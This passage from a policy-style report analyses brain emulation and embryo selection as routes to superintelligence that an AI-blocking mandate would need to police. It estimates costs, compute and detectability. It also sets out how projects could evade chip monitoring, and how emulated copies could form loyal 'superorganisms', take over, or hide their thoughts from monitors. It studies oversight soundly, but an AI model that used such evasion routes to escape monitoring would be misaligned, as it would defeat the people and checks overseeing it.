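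Brain mapping is far less advanced in mammals. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons, and by early 2025 researchers had fully checked the output fibres of about 1,700 of them. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is 0.00007% of a brain, and its first release included 104 checked cells.

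### What a map costs

Checking has been the most expensive part. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a large mouse neuron, with its longer and more tangled branches, can take 40 hours. Schons compares what maps have cost per neuron with what a billion-dollar map would require:

| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm connectome, 1986 | $16,500 |
| Recent maps of small animals | about $100 |
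| Mouse, checking alone | about $1,000 |
| Whole mouse brain for $1 billion | $10 |
| Whole human brain for $1 billion | $0.01 |

At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

The cost of mapping a mouse brain may fall quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and checking the result another $7–21 billion. Two years later Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system that assesses whether a traced neuron has a biologically plausible shape. It sped up checking 84-fold on high-quality images. If that gain held for a whole mouse brain, checking would cost $80–250 million, about as much as imaging. Schons therefore expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars or less, and later ones tens of millions.

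A human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse's. Schons multiplies the mouse figures by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one, at current equipment prices. Finishing within a decade would take 30,000 electron microscopes running at once. Light microscopes are cheaper but slow at this resolution. At the speed of the 6.5-hour experiment, one would need about 900,000 years. A faster design already records 56 times as many data points per second, though too coarsely to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with the finer preparation, 16,000 such microscopes could image a human brain in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $3–4 billion, before staff, chemicals and computing.

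### Learning how the neurons behave

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how they respond to one another. The second step uses recordings from living animals to work out the missing numbers, such as how strongly a synapse acts and how fast a neuron recovers after firing. It must also work out the rules for how these numbers change as the animal learns.

Researchers can film neurons that carry a protein that glows when the neurons are active. Most of these films capture only 1 to 30 frames per second, while some neurons fire more than 200 times per second. Electrodes catch every spike, but only from a few thousand neurons at most. No experiment has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons individually. Even the worm is difficult to record, because it twists as it crawls and its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second.

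Zanichelli and colleagues regard data as a more fundamental limit than hardware. The worm C. elegans has about 300 neurons, and its wiring has been public for forty years. Schons notes that a single computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so a lack of computing power does not explain why nobody has emulated the worm.

The worm also shows how much a wiring map can miss. In 2023 researchers stimulated single neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Most emulation models leave these chemicals out.

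Recording a brain without interfering also leaves it unclear which neurons drive which. If neuron B always fires just after neuron A, A may be driving B, or an unrecorded third neuron may be driving both. A model based on either explanation could match the recording equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to activate A alone and see whether B fires, then repeat this for very many neurons.

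A model with few assumptions about biology needs even more data. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. The team estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data.

Nobody expects to record every neuron in a living human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it will never be possible. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then using those relationships to set the values in a model of a preserved human brain. This idea has some support, since the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Human brain emulation depends on this approach, which Schons still considers speculative.

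The rules of learning may be the hardest part of a brain to emulate. Researchers would need to observe a synapse repeatedly in a living brain to see how it changes over weeks, but the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish several times, but these may not behave as they would in an animal.

### How well the models work

The third step combines the map and the numbers in a running program, ideally connected to a simulated body. The table shows the state of all three steps for the five species Zanichelli and colleagues cover, with the new fly map added.

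| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once, cell by cell | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | all | about 50% | 136 neurons steer a simulated body in a realistic zigzag |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | imaged; checking under way in 2025 | about 80%, once a second | forecasts activity for up to 30 seconds, best at short range |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | all | roughly the upper third of the brain | correct in 91% of 164 tests |
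| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | about 1% | predicts how visual neurons respond to new films |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | about 100 neurons per probe | correlation of 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex |

The most impressive result comes from a very simple model of the fly brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated about 127,400 neurons, connected as they are in the real brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires, as the circuits on a neuromorphic chip do. The researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. The model then predicted which neurons would respond to other tastes or to a touch on the antenna, and which the fly needed for feeding and grooming. Experiments on real flies confirmed 91% of the predictions.

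This is good evidence that wiring alone explains a lot about simple reflexes. But the model's neurons were silent until stimulated, and it had no hormones and could not learn. Both behaviours were also already well understood, which made them easier to predict than courtship, for example.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds shares, connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. The simulated fly cannot form memories. The article also gives its behavioural accuracy as 91%, but this is probably the 2024 figure, which measured something else. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly* reports that after the male fly map appeared, hobbyists connected it to the video games Doom and Super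 Mario 64.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) suggests that lifelike movement in a simulated body is weak evidence of brain emulation unless the builders can show that the connections between brain and body also come from biology. Researchers at the University of Washington deliberately mismatched the two, connecting the wiring of a worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fly. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the translating network had learned to produce the walking.

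The human model in the table is a test of computing capacity. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the wiring from brain scans about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and used only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a human brain has. The correlation of 0.75 is less informative than it looks because the team had adjusted the model to fit scans of the same kind.

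### What it takes to run a brain

A single GPU can run a model of a fly's whole nervous system. For larger brains, the web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues gives the memory and speed, and Schons gives the number of GPUs:

| Brain | Memory | FLOP per second | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 × 10^15 | about 20 |
| Human | 1–3 petabytes | about 10^19 | about 20,000 |

These figures are very uncertain. In the full report, emulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP per second, 50 to 100 times less than the figure in its summary. The estimates are uncertain mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The simplest model neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. One that tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through its membrane takes from a few hundred to over a thousand, and dividing the neuron into several compartments multiplies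 the figure further. Modelling every atom is infeasible even for one neuron.

The human figure is also 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to match the brain, and much of the gap comes from how the program handles synapses. If a brain has 1.7 × 10^14 synapses and the program updates each one 10,000 times per second, at 8 FLOP per update, the synapses take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. But a typical neuron fires only about once per second, so almost all of these updates change nothing. If the program updated a synapse only when a spike arrived, the synapses would take about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, close to Carlsmith's figure.

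GPUs are bad at such irregular work. A 2026 online memo on whether emulation could help make AI safe puts the realistic saving at 10- to 50-fold. Memory then becomes the limit. Holding 1 to 3 petabytes takes 12,500 to 37,500 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. The memo gives a similar range of 10,000 to 40,000, with a running cost of $20,000 to $80,000 per hour and a top speed of about five times the speed of human thought.

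Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, could barely hold an emulation of a mouse brain. A human emulation would need 600 to 2,500 times as many chips. They would draw 7 to 28 megawatts before cooling, and clusters of that size are among the easier ones to detect. A group trying to stay under the limit could keep most of the model on disks and run it slowly. But if running the emulation in real time takes 20,000 GPUs, 16 would need more than three years to simulate one day of thought, even if the disks caused no delay.

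Neuromorphic chips could weaken this protection because they are designed to run spiking networks with known connections. By the earlier estimate, about 780 Hala Points could hold a brain's synapses using 2 megawatts, but it is unclear whether their simple model neurons would be detailed enough for emulation.

### What a chip watch would notice

Microscopes and slicing machines contain almost no AI chips, so a guardian that only watches chips could miss the scanning. Tracing the neurons is easier to notice because it takes far more chips. Google used thousands of its own AI chips to trace the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. Better software and protein barcodes may reduce the work, but probably not enough for 16 H100s to do it. But tracing neurons is image analysis, which hospitals and biology laboratories do all the time. The draft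 agreement would not count it as training, so inspectors who found a cluster doing it might have no reason to object.

The hardest work is over by the time anyone needs a large cluster to run the brain. The finished map is much smaller than the images used to make it. At about 100 bits for each of 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, it takes up 2 petabytes and fits on about a hundred large hard drives. A guardian that discovered the project at this stage could seize the computers, but it would also have to find every copy of the map.

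### When emulation could arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years if researchers get about $100 million. If that succeeds, he suggests that a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His budget for the human emulation is lower than the $100 billion he gives for a first map at current prices, so it already depends on equipment getting much cheaper.

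Researchers would have to combine data from many brains to build the first human emulation, so it would probably not reproduce any particular person. Copying one person's memories and character would be even harder.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up tracing, because tissue takes time to prepare and the project has dozens of steps that depend on one another. The 2026 memo estimates the least time these steps would take with the help of superintelligent AI: 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons behave, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. The total is about six months if everything works the first time, but more likely over a year.

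In an open race, emulation would come too late to matter. It is decades away unless advanced AI speeds it up, and by then somebody would already have a better and cheaper machine. The memo concludes that emulation is likely to affect the arrival of superintelligence only if a global moratorium on AI gives it time to mature. It multiplies two guesses of 10% each to get about a 1% chance that such a moratorium happens and emulations turn out to be useful.

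The memo treats emulation as a possible aid to safety, but its argument about timing applies equally to emulation as a rival. A successful blocking mandate would itself be the moratorium. If it lasted from the late 2020s to the 2050s, it would cover Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The ban would slow emulation by withholding the superintelligent AI that makes the one-year schedule possible. But it might also speed emulation up, because investors now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and a small part of that would pay for everything on Schons's list. Existing AI tools would also remain available, and PATHFINDER removed most of the cost of checking without being superintelligent.

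### Where a guardian could stop it

The scanning facility is the best place to enforce a ban. Zanichelli and colleagues compare it to a modern semiconductor factory, with thousands of microscopes working in parallel. An order for 30,000 electron microscopes would be impossible to hide. Expansion microscopy is harder to control because it uses light microscopes and chemicals that many biology laboratories have, and a project could split one brain among many sites. Even so, buying 16,000 fast microscopes of a design not yet on the market would be conspicuous.

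Storage is a temporary obstacle. Raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Existing software can compress such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which leaves 16 to 22 exabytes. Only the largest companies and governments could store that much today, but storage keeps getting cheaper.

Restricting access to preserved human brains would probably not stop a determined group from mapping one. Scanning needs tissue in excellent condition, and the law and medical ethics restrict who may use it, but the group would need only one donor. Studying how human neurons behave takes many more samples, which mostly come from surgery, so hospitals would have some chance of noticing unusual demand.

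The researchers are easier to watch, because there are few of them and they publish most of their work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Those numbers are similar to the technical staff of the top AI companies, whom Scher and colleagues considered few enough for inspectors to interview. But emulation methods also help other scientists study epilepsy, memory and mental illness, so a guardian that restricted them early would give up medical knowledge to prevent something decades away.

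A guardian could probably wait for a clearer sign, the successful emulation of a mouse brain. Because scanning destroys the brain, a project that collected the wrong information could not rescan it, so researchers would want to succeed with a mouse before they attempted a human. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse emulation to lead to massive investment in human ones. On Schons's dates, the guardian would then have roughly ten years to act.

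## Emulated people as rivals, and AI built from partial brain models

A faithful emulation of an ordinary person, running at human speed, would be about as capable as that person. But because the emulation is software, its owner could run it faster, copy it and alter it, which could turn it into a superintelligence or part of one.

*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book, describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they take. Running an emulation faster leads towards the speed form, copying it towards the collective form, and altering it towards the quality form.

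### Speed and copying

Anna Salamon illustrates the value of speed with the nuclear bomb in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman. The United States built the bomb four years before its nearest rival. If a country with that lead emulated its researchers and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, they could do 4,000 years of work before anyone caught up.

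Current chips could not do this, since the 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety puts the top speed on GPUs at about five times human speed. Even with faster chips, the rest of the world would not speed up. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagines emulations with bodies 7 millimetres tall that think and move about 260 times faster than people. To them, a week-long chemical reaction would seem to take five years. At 1,000 times human speed, a three-month training run would seem to take 250 years, so extreme speed would help an emulated AI researcher more with theory than with large experiments.

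Copying an emulation saves the time it takes to raise and train a person. Hanson points out that a copy is ready to work immediately, so the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them. *The Age of Em* describes training one emulation for a job and copying it a million times. Hanson thinks the world economy might then double every few weeks.

A company that runs 1,000 copies of a good researcher at ten times human speed gets 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 person-years of work in one year. If one emulation at human speed takes about 20,000 GPUs, as Schons estimates, this workforce needs 200 million, roughly 13 times the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025. If Carlsmith's much lower figure is right and memory is no obstacle, 10,000 H100s are enough. Scher and colleagues expect to find even a cluster of that size fairly easily.

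Running 1,000 copies of an emulated person at ten times human speed yields 10,000 person-years of work a year, but it doesn't make their thinking any better. Suppose a project takes 10,000 person-years, and 1% of the work must be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before. That part is 100 years of thought, which takes ten years at ten times human speed. The 1,000 copies finish the other 9,900 person-years in about one year, so the project takes about 11 years. Doubling the number of copies would save only about six months, while doubling their speed would save about five and a half years.

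Copies of one person also share that person's knowledge and blind spots. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, notes that a hundred clones of somebody who doesn't understand nuclear physics would not understand it either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* calculated that important discoveries per scientist fell at least 1,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew. Others replied that the easy discoveries came first. Either way, adding researchers of ordinary ability gives diminishing returns.

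A fast, well-organised team of copies could still be far more capable than any human institution. One emulation could not destroy humanity, so it would not count as artificial superintelligence under the draft agreement, but a million copies might. An inspector would therefore need to know what the program is, how many copies are running and how fast they run.

### Experiments on copies

Altering an emulation could improve the quality of its thinking, but nobody knows by how much. In his 2019 draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin argues that an emulated person would find it hard to improve itself. It could not understand its own workings, because its code would be very large and messy and its working memory would be no better than a human's. He expects drug-like stimulation to give only small gains.

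*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a method that does not require such understanding. An experimenter makes thousands or millions of copies of an emulation and gives each a different education, or a change that imitates a drug, an operation or a genetic variant. The experimenter tests them all, keeps the best as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. Shulman expects most changes to the brain software to cause impairment or mental illness, but a few to help.

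This is a good answer to Turchin, since evolution also improved brains without understanding them. But the method would be slow at first. By Schons's figure, running a million copies at human speed would take 20 billion GPUs, and the experimenter would have to wait for the results of each education. Self-improvement by this method is a danger mainly once emulations are cheap to run.

### Copies that act as one

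Shulman also describes an easier way to get more work out of unaltered emulations. An owner saves an emulation when it is rested and concentrating well. For each short task, the owner starts a copy from that saved state and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could make emulations several times more productive on tasks that take less than about an hour.

Most people would object to being deleted every hour, so Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people might already accept deletion, since more than a third of philosophers in a 2009 survey leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death. As copying pushed wages down to the cost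 of computing, even slightly more productive groups could outbid everyone else for hardware.

A superorganism would be an unusually dangerous rival. Shulman gives the example of a country that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would find that loss appalling, but a superorganism could regard it as normal deletion and make new copies afterwards.

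A project staffed by emulated people would also be harder to infiltrate. The draft agreement relies on informants to find small projects, and any one of a hundred human employees might talk. If the employees were copies of one loyal person, regularly reset to a saved state, the guardian could not expect any informants among them.

Shulman suggests that guardians could use the same loyalty. Two countries that distrust each other could form teams from copies of each side's trusted emulations to search for treaty violations. Any team member could raise the alarm independently, using public messages too short to carry hidden information. After an inspection, the teams would return to their earlier saved states and forget any military secrets they had seen. This could keep inspectors from acting as spies, but both sides would have to trust the computers that run the teams.

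A government could even assign a separate copy to watch each resident. Shulman notes that this could stop people from making weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but could also support a permanent dictatorship.

### Human values to begin with

Many people who worry about superintelligence would still prefer emulations to other kinds of AI. An emulated person starts with human values and common sense, so nobody has to program them in. Turchin adds that people know how humans usually go wrong, and that testers could correct an emulation's faults, whereas the first serious fault in another kind of powerful AI might kill everyone.

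*Superintelligence 27*, which summarises Bostrom's discussion of this question, gives several objections. An altered emulation's behaviour would be much harder to predict. Copying somebody's values may require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work, so a company could stop improving the emulation once it was profitable, before it had copied the values accurately. Human nature may also be a poor template, since people are often not very nice.

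Bad owners could also gain control of faithful emulations. Hanson warns that if thieves stole a single copy of a person, millions of copies might be tortured into working as slaves. Torture would leave no physical mark. He imagines emulated people keeping their brains in casings that self-destruct if anyone breaks in.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the risk of emulation depends strongly on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation seems comparatively safe, and publishing the methods makes it safer. If thieves can easily take over other people's computers, emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries, and publishing the methods may increase that risk.

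Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If a guardian delayed emulation for thirty years while chips kept improving, the first emulation could immediately run fast and in many copies. A mandate that limits the stock of chips would reduce this risk.

Emulation might not remove the need for a guardian either. Salamon argues that a world with emulations is unstable because emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than people can. They might use the extra time described in her nuclear example to work more carefully, but somebody would still have to stop the researchers who didn't.

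### Brain-inspired AI before emulation

Work on brain emulation may become dangerous long before anybody completes an emulation. In The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that such work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. He uses the term for AI that borrows some of the brain's principles without reproducing a particular brain. Such AI could run on ordinary GPUs, without neuromorphic chips.

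According to Eth, Bostrom considers AI built from partial brain models less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. It would be messier than a designed system and, unlike an emulation, would not have a particular person's values. Its makers could copy the brain's ability to learn without also copying whatever makes people care about one another.

An online critic of emulation research develops this into an argument that such research is harmful on balance:

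1. A useful emulation needs accurate models of many things, including different cell types, chemical signals and the slow changes by which the brain learns.
2. Researchers will solve these problems gradually, and some will be much harder than others.
3. They will therefore be able to model powerful parts of the brain well before they can emulate a whole person.
4. AI developers will take those parts, enlarge them and train them. For example, they might combine many copies of a mouse's cortex.
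5. The benefits come only from a complete human emulation, but the danger comes from partial success, which is much more likely.

The critic doubts that secrecy would help, because researchers change jobs and merely learning that something is possible encourages others to try it. Leaving out the brain's learning rules would make a partial model less dangerous, but the result might act like a person for thirty seconds and then fail to form any new ideas. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make the model more capable but no more human.

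Hanson's account of emulation gives a reason to doubt that emulation research would help AI developers much. He compares emulation to moving a program to a new computer, which programmers can do without understanding the program as long as they understand the language it is written in. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg similarly concluded that emulation research need not reveal much that helps AI developers. One reply to the critic adds that researchers can already see every number inside a language model and still don't understand its algorithms.

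These are reasonable objections to the idea that a wiring map would reveal how intelligence works. They are weaker against the critic's main point, because a developer can enlarge and train a part copied from the brain without understanding it. The critic concedes that AI has not gained much from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to how little of the brain neuroscientists have managed to emulate.

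Byrnes, who expects brain-like AI to need only a few chips, agrees that a project aiming at complete human emulation would probably do more harm than good. He thinks that as soon as people understand the brain well enough to emulate it, they will also know how to build brain-like AI, and somebody will build that before anyone finishes an emulation. He still strongly supports mapping the brain's connections.

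Byrnes bases this on a division between two parts of the brain. The cortex and a few other regions learn, and understanding how would lead almost directly to superintelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits for innate drives such as hunger, and he thinks they also contain the circuits behind compassion and friendship. He wants researchers to understand the drives first, so that developers could give an AI something like them.

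A wiring map should help more with understanding the innate drives than with understanding how the cortex learns. A map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned and only indirectly how it learns, and neuroscientists have already studied small samples of cortex in great detail. The innate drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, each wired differently for its own job. Byrnes says researchers carefully describe only about ten groups a year, and at that rate 2,000 groups would take 200 years.

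Marblestone and Payne make a related case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They argue that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that mapping these structures could help researchers design better goals for AI.

The critic accepts that mapping alone is safer than a full emulation project, but expects a published map to make partial brain models easier to build. The critic and Byrnes disagree partly about strategy. The critic puts more weight on delay, while Byrnes doubts anyone can stop AI research for very long, so he accepts a small risk of speeding it up in return for knowledge that could make AI safe.

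A guardian that has already stopped other AI research has particular reason to worry about spillover, because emulation projects would be among the few legal places left to study how intelligence works. A complete human emulation would probably need a large, conspicuous cluster. But if Byrnes is right about hardware, an AI built from the same discoveries might run on ten H100s, which would make it much harder to detect.

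### Emulated guardians and emulated designers

Turchin thinks Goertzel's AI Nanny would be nearly as hard to control as any other superintelligence. He proposes carrying out the blocking mandate with a guardian of human-level intelligence, made from an emulated person, or "upload".

The volunteer would train for years in science, moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and would need to be comfortable being copied and restarted. Doctors would then end their life and preserve the brain for scanning. After tests, many copies would run as the world's first and only general AI, perhaps alongside other emulated people in a council. Simpler AI programs would record the copies' thoughts, moderate their emotions, watch for mental illness and prevent unauthorised copying.

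Turchin himself warns that people with power tend to abuse it, and that someone who seems ideal may be a psychopath who is good at pretending. An emulated guardian would lose its body and friends, and may feel like a prisoner or a slave. Turchin also admits that brain scanning is far behind other AI research, so he considers a rough functional model of a human mind, or a government agency assisted by narrow AI, more plausible.

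Some of Turchin's reassurances are too optimistic. He writes that an upload could not hide its thoughts, because they would appear as an inner monologue. This assumes that observers could translate the activity of billions of neurons into words, and that people plan only in words. He also says that the guardian would prevent spillover, but it cannot do so while researchers are still building it.

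Other plans use emulated people as designers. In a well-known example of a pivotal act, a limited AI scans fifty researchers and runs the emulations at 10,000 times human speed, so each has 27 years of thinking time per day to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. By Schons's figure, this would take 10 billion GPUs, but the AI in the example also has molecular manufacturing and might use it to build better computers.

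A total ban on emulation would rule out all these plans. If the designers exempt themselves, they have to explain why their own emulations are safe and everyone else's are not. They also have to develop the technology, and anyone who steals or rediscovers it could use it against them.

### Pressure inside the designing group

Stopping every rival may not give the designers as much time as they expect. Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes a group of people with enhanced intelligence who build a limited AI that works perfectly as their guardian. It emulates them, keeps them calm and sane, and removes all danger from outside projects. They can take as long as they like to choose the goals of a much more powerful AI, which they can launch by majority vote.

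The group has been improving itself in stages, giving each new enhancement to only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. After the emulation, the most recently enhanced members realise that their values have changed. If the others find out, they can take away those members' votes, so the changed members have a reason to get the powerful AI launched soon, while they can still influence its design. They are also the most capable people in the group, and may be very persuasive.

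The danger is that the group launches an AI whose goals nobody has properly examined. Cederborg argues that knowing how to give an AI a chosen goal does not make people good at finding flaws in that goal. He cites a prominent proposal for combining everyone's idealised wishes through a kind of parliament. For years nobody noticed that it would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

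The story relies on many details, and Cederborg does not say it is likely. He offers it as one example of a general problem, and a simpler example involves no emulation. Suppose a launch requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and the majority that favours one plan is slowly shrinking. Its members may decide to launch before they lose the power to.

A guardian could reduce this pressure by refusing any launch before a fixed date, however the vote goes. The members with changed values would then gain less from hurrying. But they could still try to win control of the group before that date, and a long delay has drawbacks. Shulman's method of resetting emulations would stop their values from drifting, but they would also forget what they had learned.

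### Rules for scanning and running

A mandate could restrict emulation at several points.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban scanning of whole human brains | acts before anybody has a map to copy | leaves partial brain models and animal research alone |
| Ban running human emulations | uses the existing watch on large clusters | gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper, and maps can stay hidden |
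| License scanning and running | lets the guardian keep emulated inspectors or designers | gives great power to whoever holds the licences |
| Limit speed and copies | keeps each emulation close to an ordinary person | requires inspectors to check what computers are doing |

A ban on running emulations would be fairly easy to enforce at first, while each one needs a large cluster. But if the hardware requirement halved every two years, it would fall from Schons's figure of 20,000 GPUs to the unmonitored limit of 16 in about 20 years. The guardian would then have to find every stored brain map, unless it had prevented the scans.

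A speed limit on emulated people does more to slow research in which each step depends on the last, while a limit on copies does more to prevent armies, mass surveillance and large-scale experiments on altered minds. Both limits are technically simple to state, but Shulman expects them to fail if countries compete, because a country that ignored them could grow much faster than the others. They would need an enforcer with worldwide reach.

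None of these rules fully prevents spillover, which may come from research on flies and mice. To prevent it, a guardian would have to restrict research on how brains learn, or at least its publication. Byrnes's distinction suggests a narrower rule that would allow mapping of deep-brain circuits but restrict models of learning in the cortex, although a map of a whole brain would contain both regions.

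Hanson opposes any delay to emulation. He expects emulations to increase total wealth so much that everyone could do better by accepting them, or at worst taxing them. Taxes might compensate people whose wages fell, but they would not stop a superorganism from taking over.

### Emulations that already exist

A guardian that discovers an illegal emulation may be dealing with a person. Hanson points out that an accurate emulation would act exactly as if it had feelings, so many people would believe that it did. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports that Sandberg sees serious ethical problems even in emulating animal brains for research. Saad (2025) argues that, well before emulations arrive, people should consider the moral consequences of how they are developed.

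Seizing the computers that run an emulated person could amount to killing somebody who has done nothing wrong, such as a stolen copy who never agreed to the project. The guardian could save the emulation's state and stop it, so that it could be restarted later, but the emulated person might object to being stored for a hundred years. The guardian could instead let the emulation keep running at human speed on a secure computer and forbid it to copy itself.

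That might be feasible for one emulation. If the guardian found a million, keeping them all running would take more hardware than its mandate is likely to allow, and their owner could have made the copies partly for that reason. The guardian would avoid this choice by stopping the project before anyone ran the first emulation.

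## Genetic and other biological enhancement of human intelligence

Unlike an emulated person, a person born with a better brain does not need a large computer. Several companies already sell the simplest kind of genetic enhancement, in which they predict the intelligence of embryos so that parents can choose among them. This adds a few IQ points at best. Stronger methods could in theory add far more, but each still lacks at least one essential step.

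The main danger for a guardian is that very able people could find better AI algorithms or speed up another route. Monitoring chips would not reveal an effort to produce such people, because scoring embryos takes little computation. Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, uses a model with about 7 million genetic variants. Scoring one embryo with it takes about 14 million multiplications and additions, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second.

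### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, and almost all of the common ones have tiny effects. To build a polygenic score, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate the effect of each variant. They then add up the estimates for the variants a person carries.

Brothers and sisters have different scores because each egg and sperm carries a random half of a parent's DNA. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and can compare them:

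1. A doctor collects eggs from the woman, and a laboratory fertilises them.
2. After about five days, an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, and a company calculates the scores.
4. The parents choose an embryo, and the clinic transfers it to the womb.

Nobody alters any DNA, so the parents could have had the same child by luck. The average benefit over picking an embryo at random is

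expected gain = E(n) × s

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos. E(n) is the average value of the largest of n numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten numbers it is 1.54.

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) introduced the best-known analysis of the method, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which came out in a journal in 2014. They assumed a spread of 7.5 points, so choosing the best of ten embryos gives 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. More embryos help less and less:

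| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if s = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points |

### The accuracy of real scores

The spread depends on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and siblings have about half as much genetic variation among them as the population does. This gives

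s = 15 × √½ × b ≈ 10.6 × b

where b is the correlation between score and IQ, estimated from siblings. A spread of 7.5 requires b to be 0.71, which means a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. No score is close to that. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the limit for common variants at about 9 points from ten embryos, and the gain from the best score of 2016–2017 at about 3.

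Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the polygenic scores available at the time. They also found that in most of the large families they studied with grown children, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was not the tallest.

An independent test gives almost the same figure. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) compared non-identical twins in England and Wales and found that b was 0.15 for general intelligence in adulthood, which gives 2.4 points for ten embryos.

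Companies report much better scores. Herasight, an American embryo-testing company, measured a b of 0.355 in 4,642 pairs of British siblings. It then corrected for random error in the intelligence test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People who take the test twice often get different results, which makes any predictor look worse than it is. The test's reliability is 0.607, and dividing 0.355 by the square root of that gives 0.456. Combining this with a smaller American sample gives about 0.45.

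Nucleus presented its newest model in September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the model explains about 19% of the variation in its sibling test, so b is about 0.44. The company's headline figure is an average gap of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, 7.2 points.

| Score | b | s | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
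|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, adults | 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
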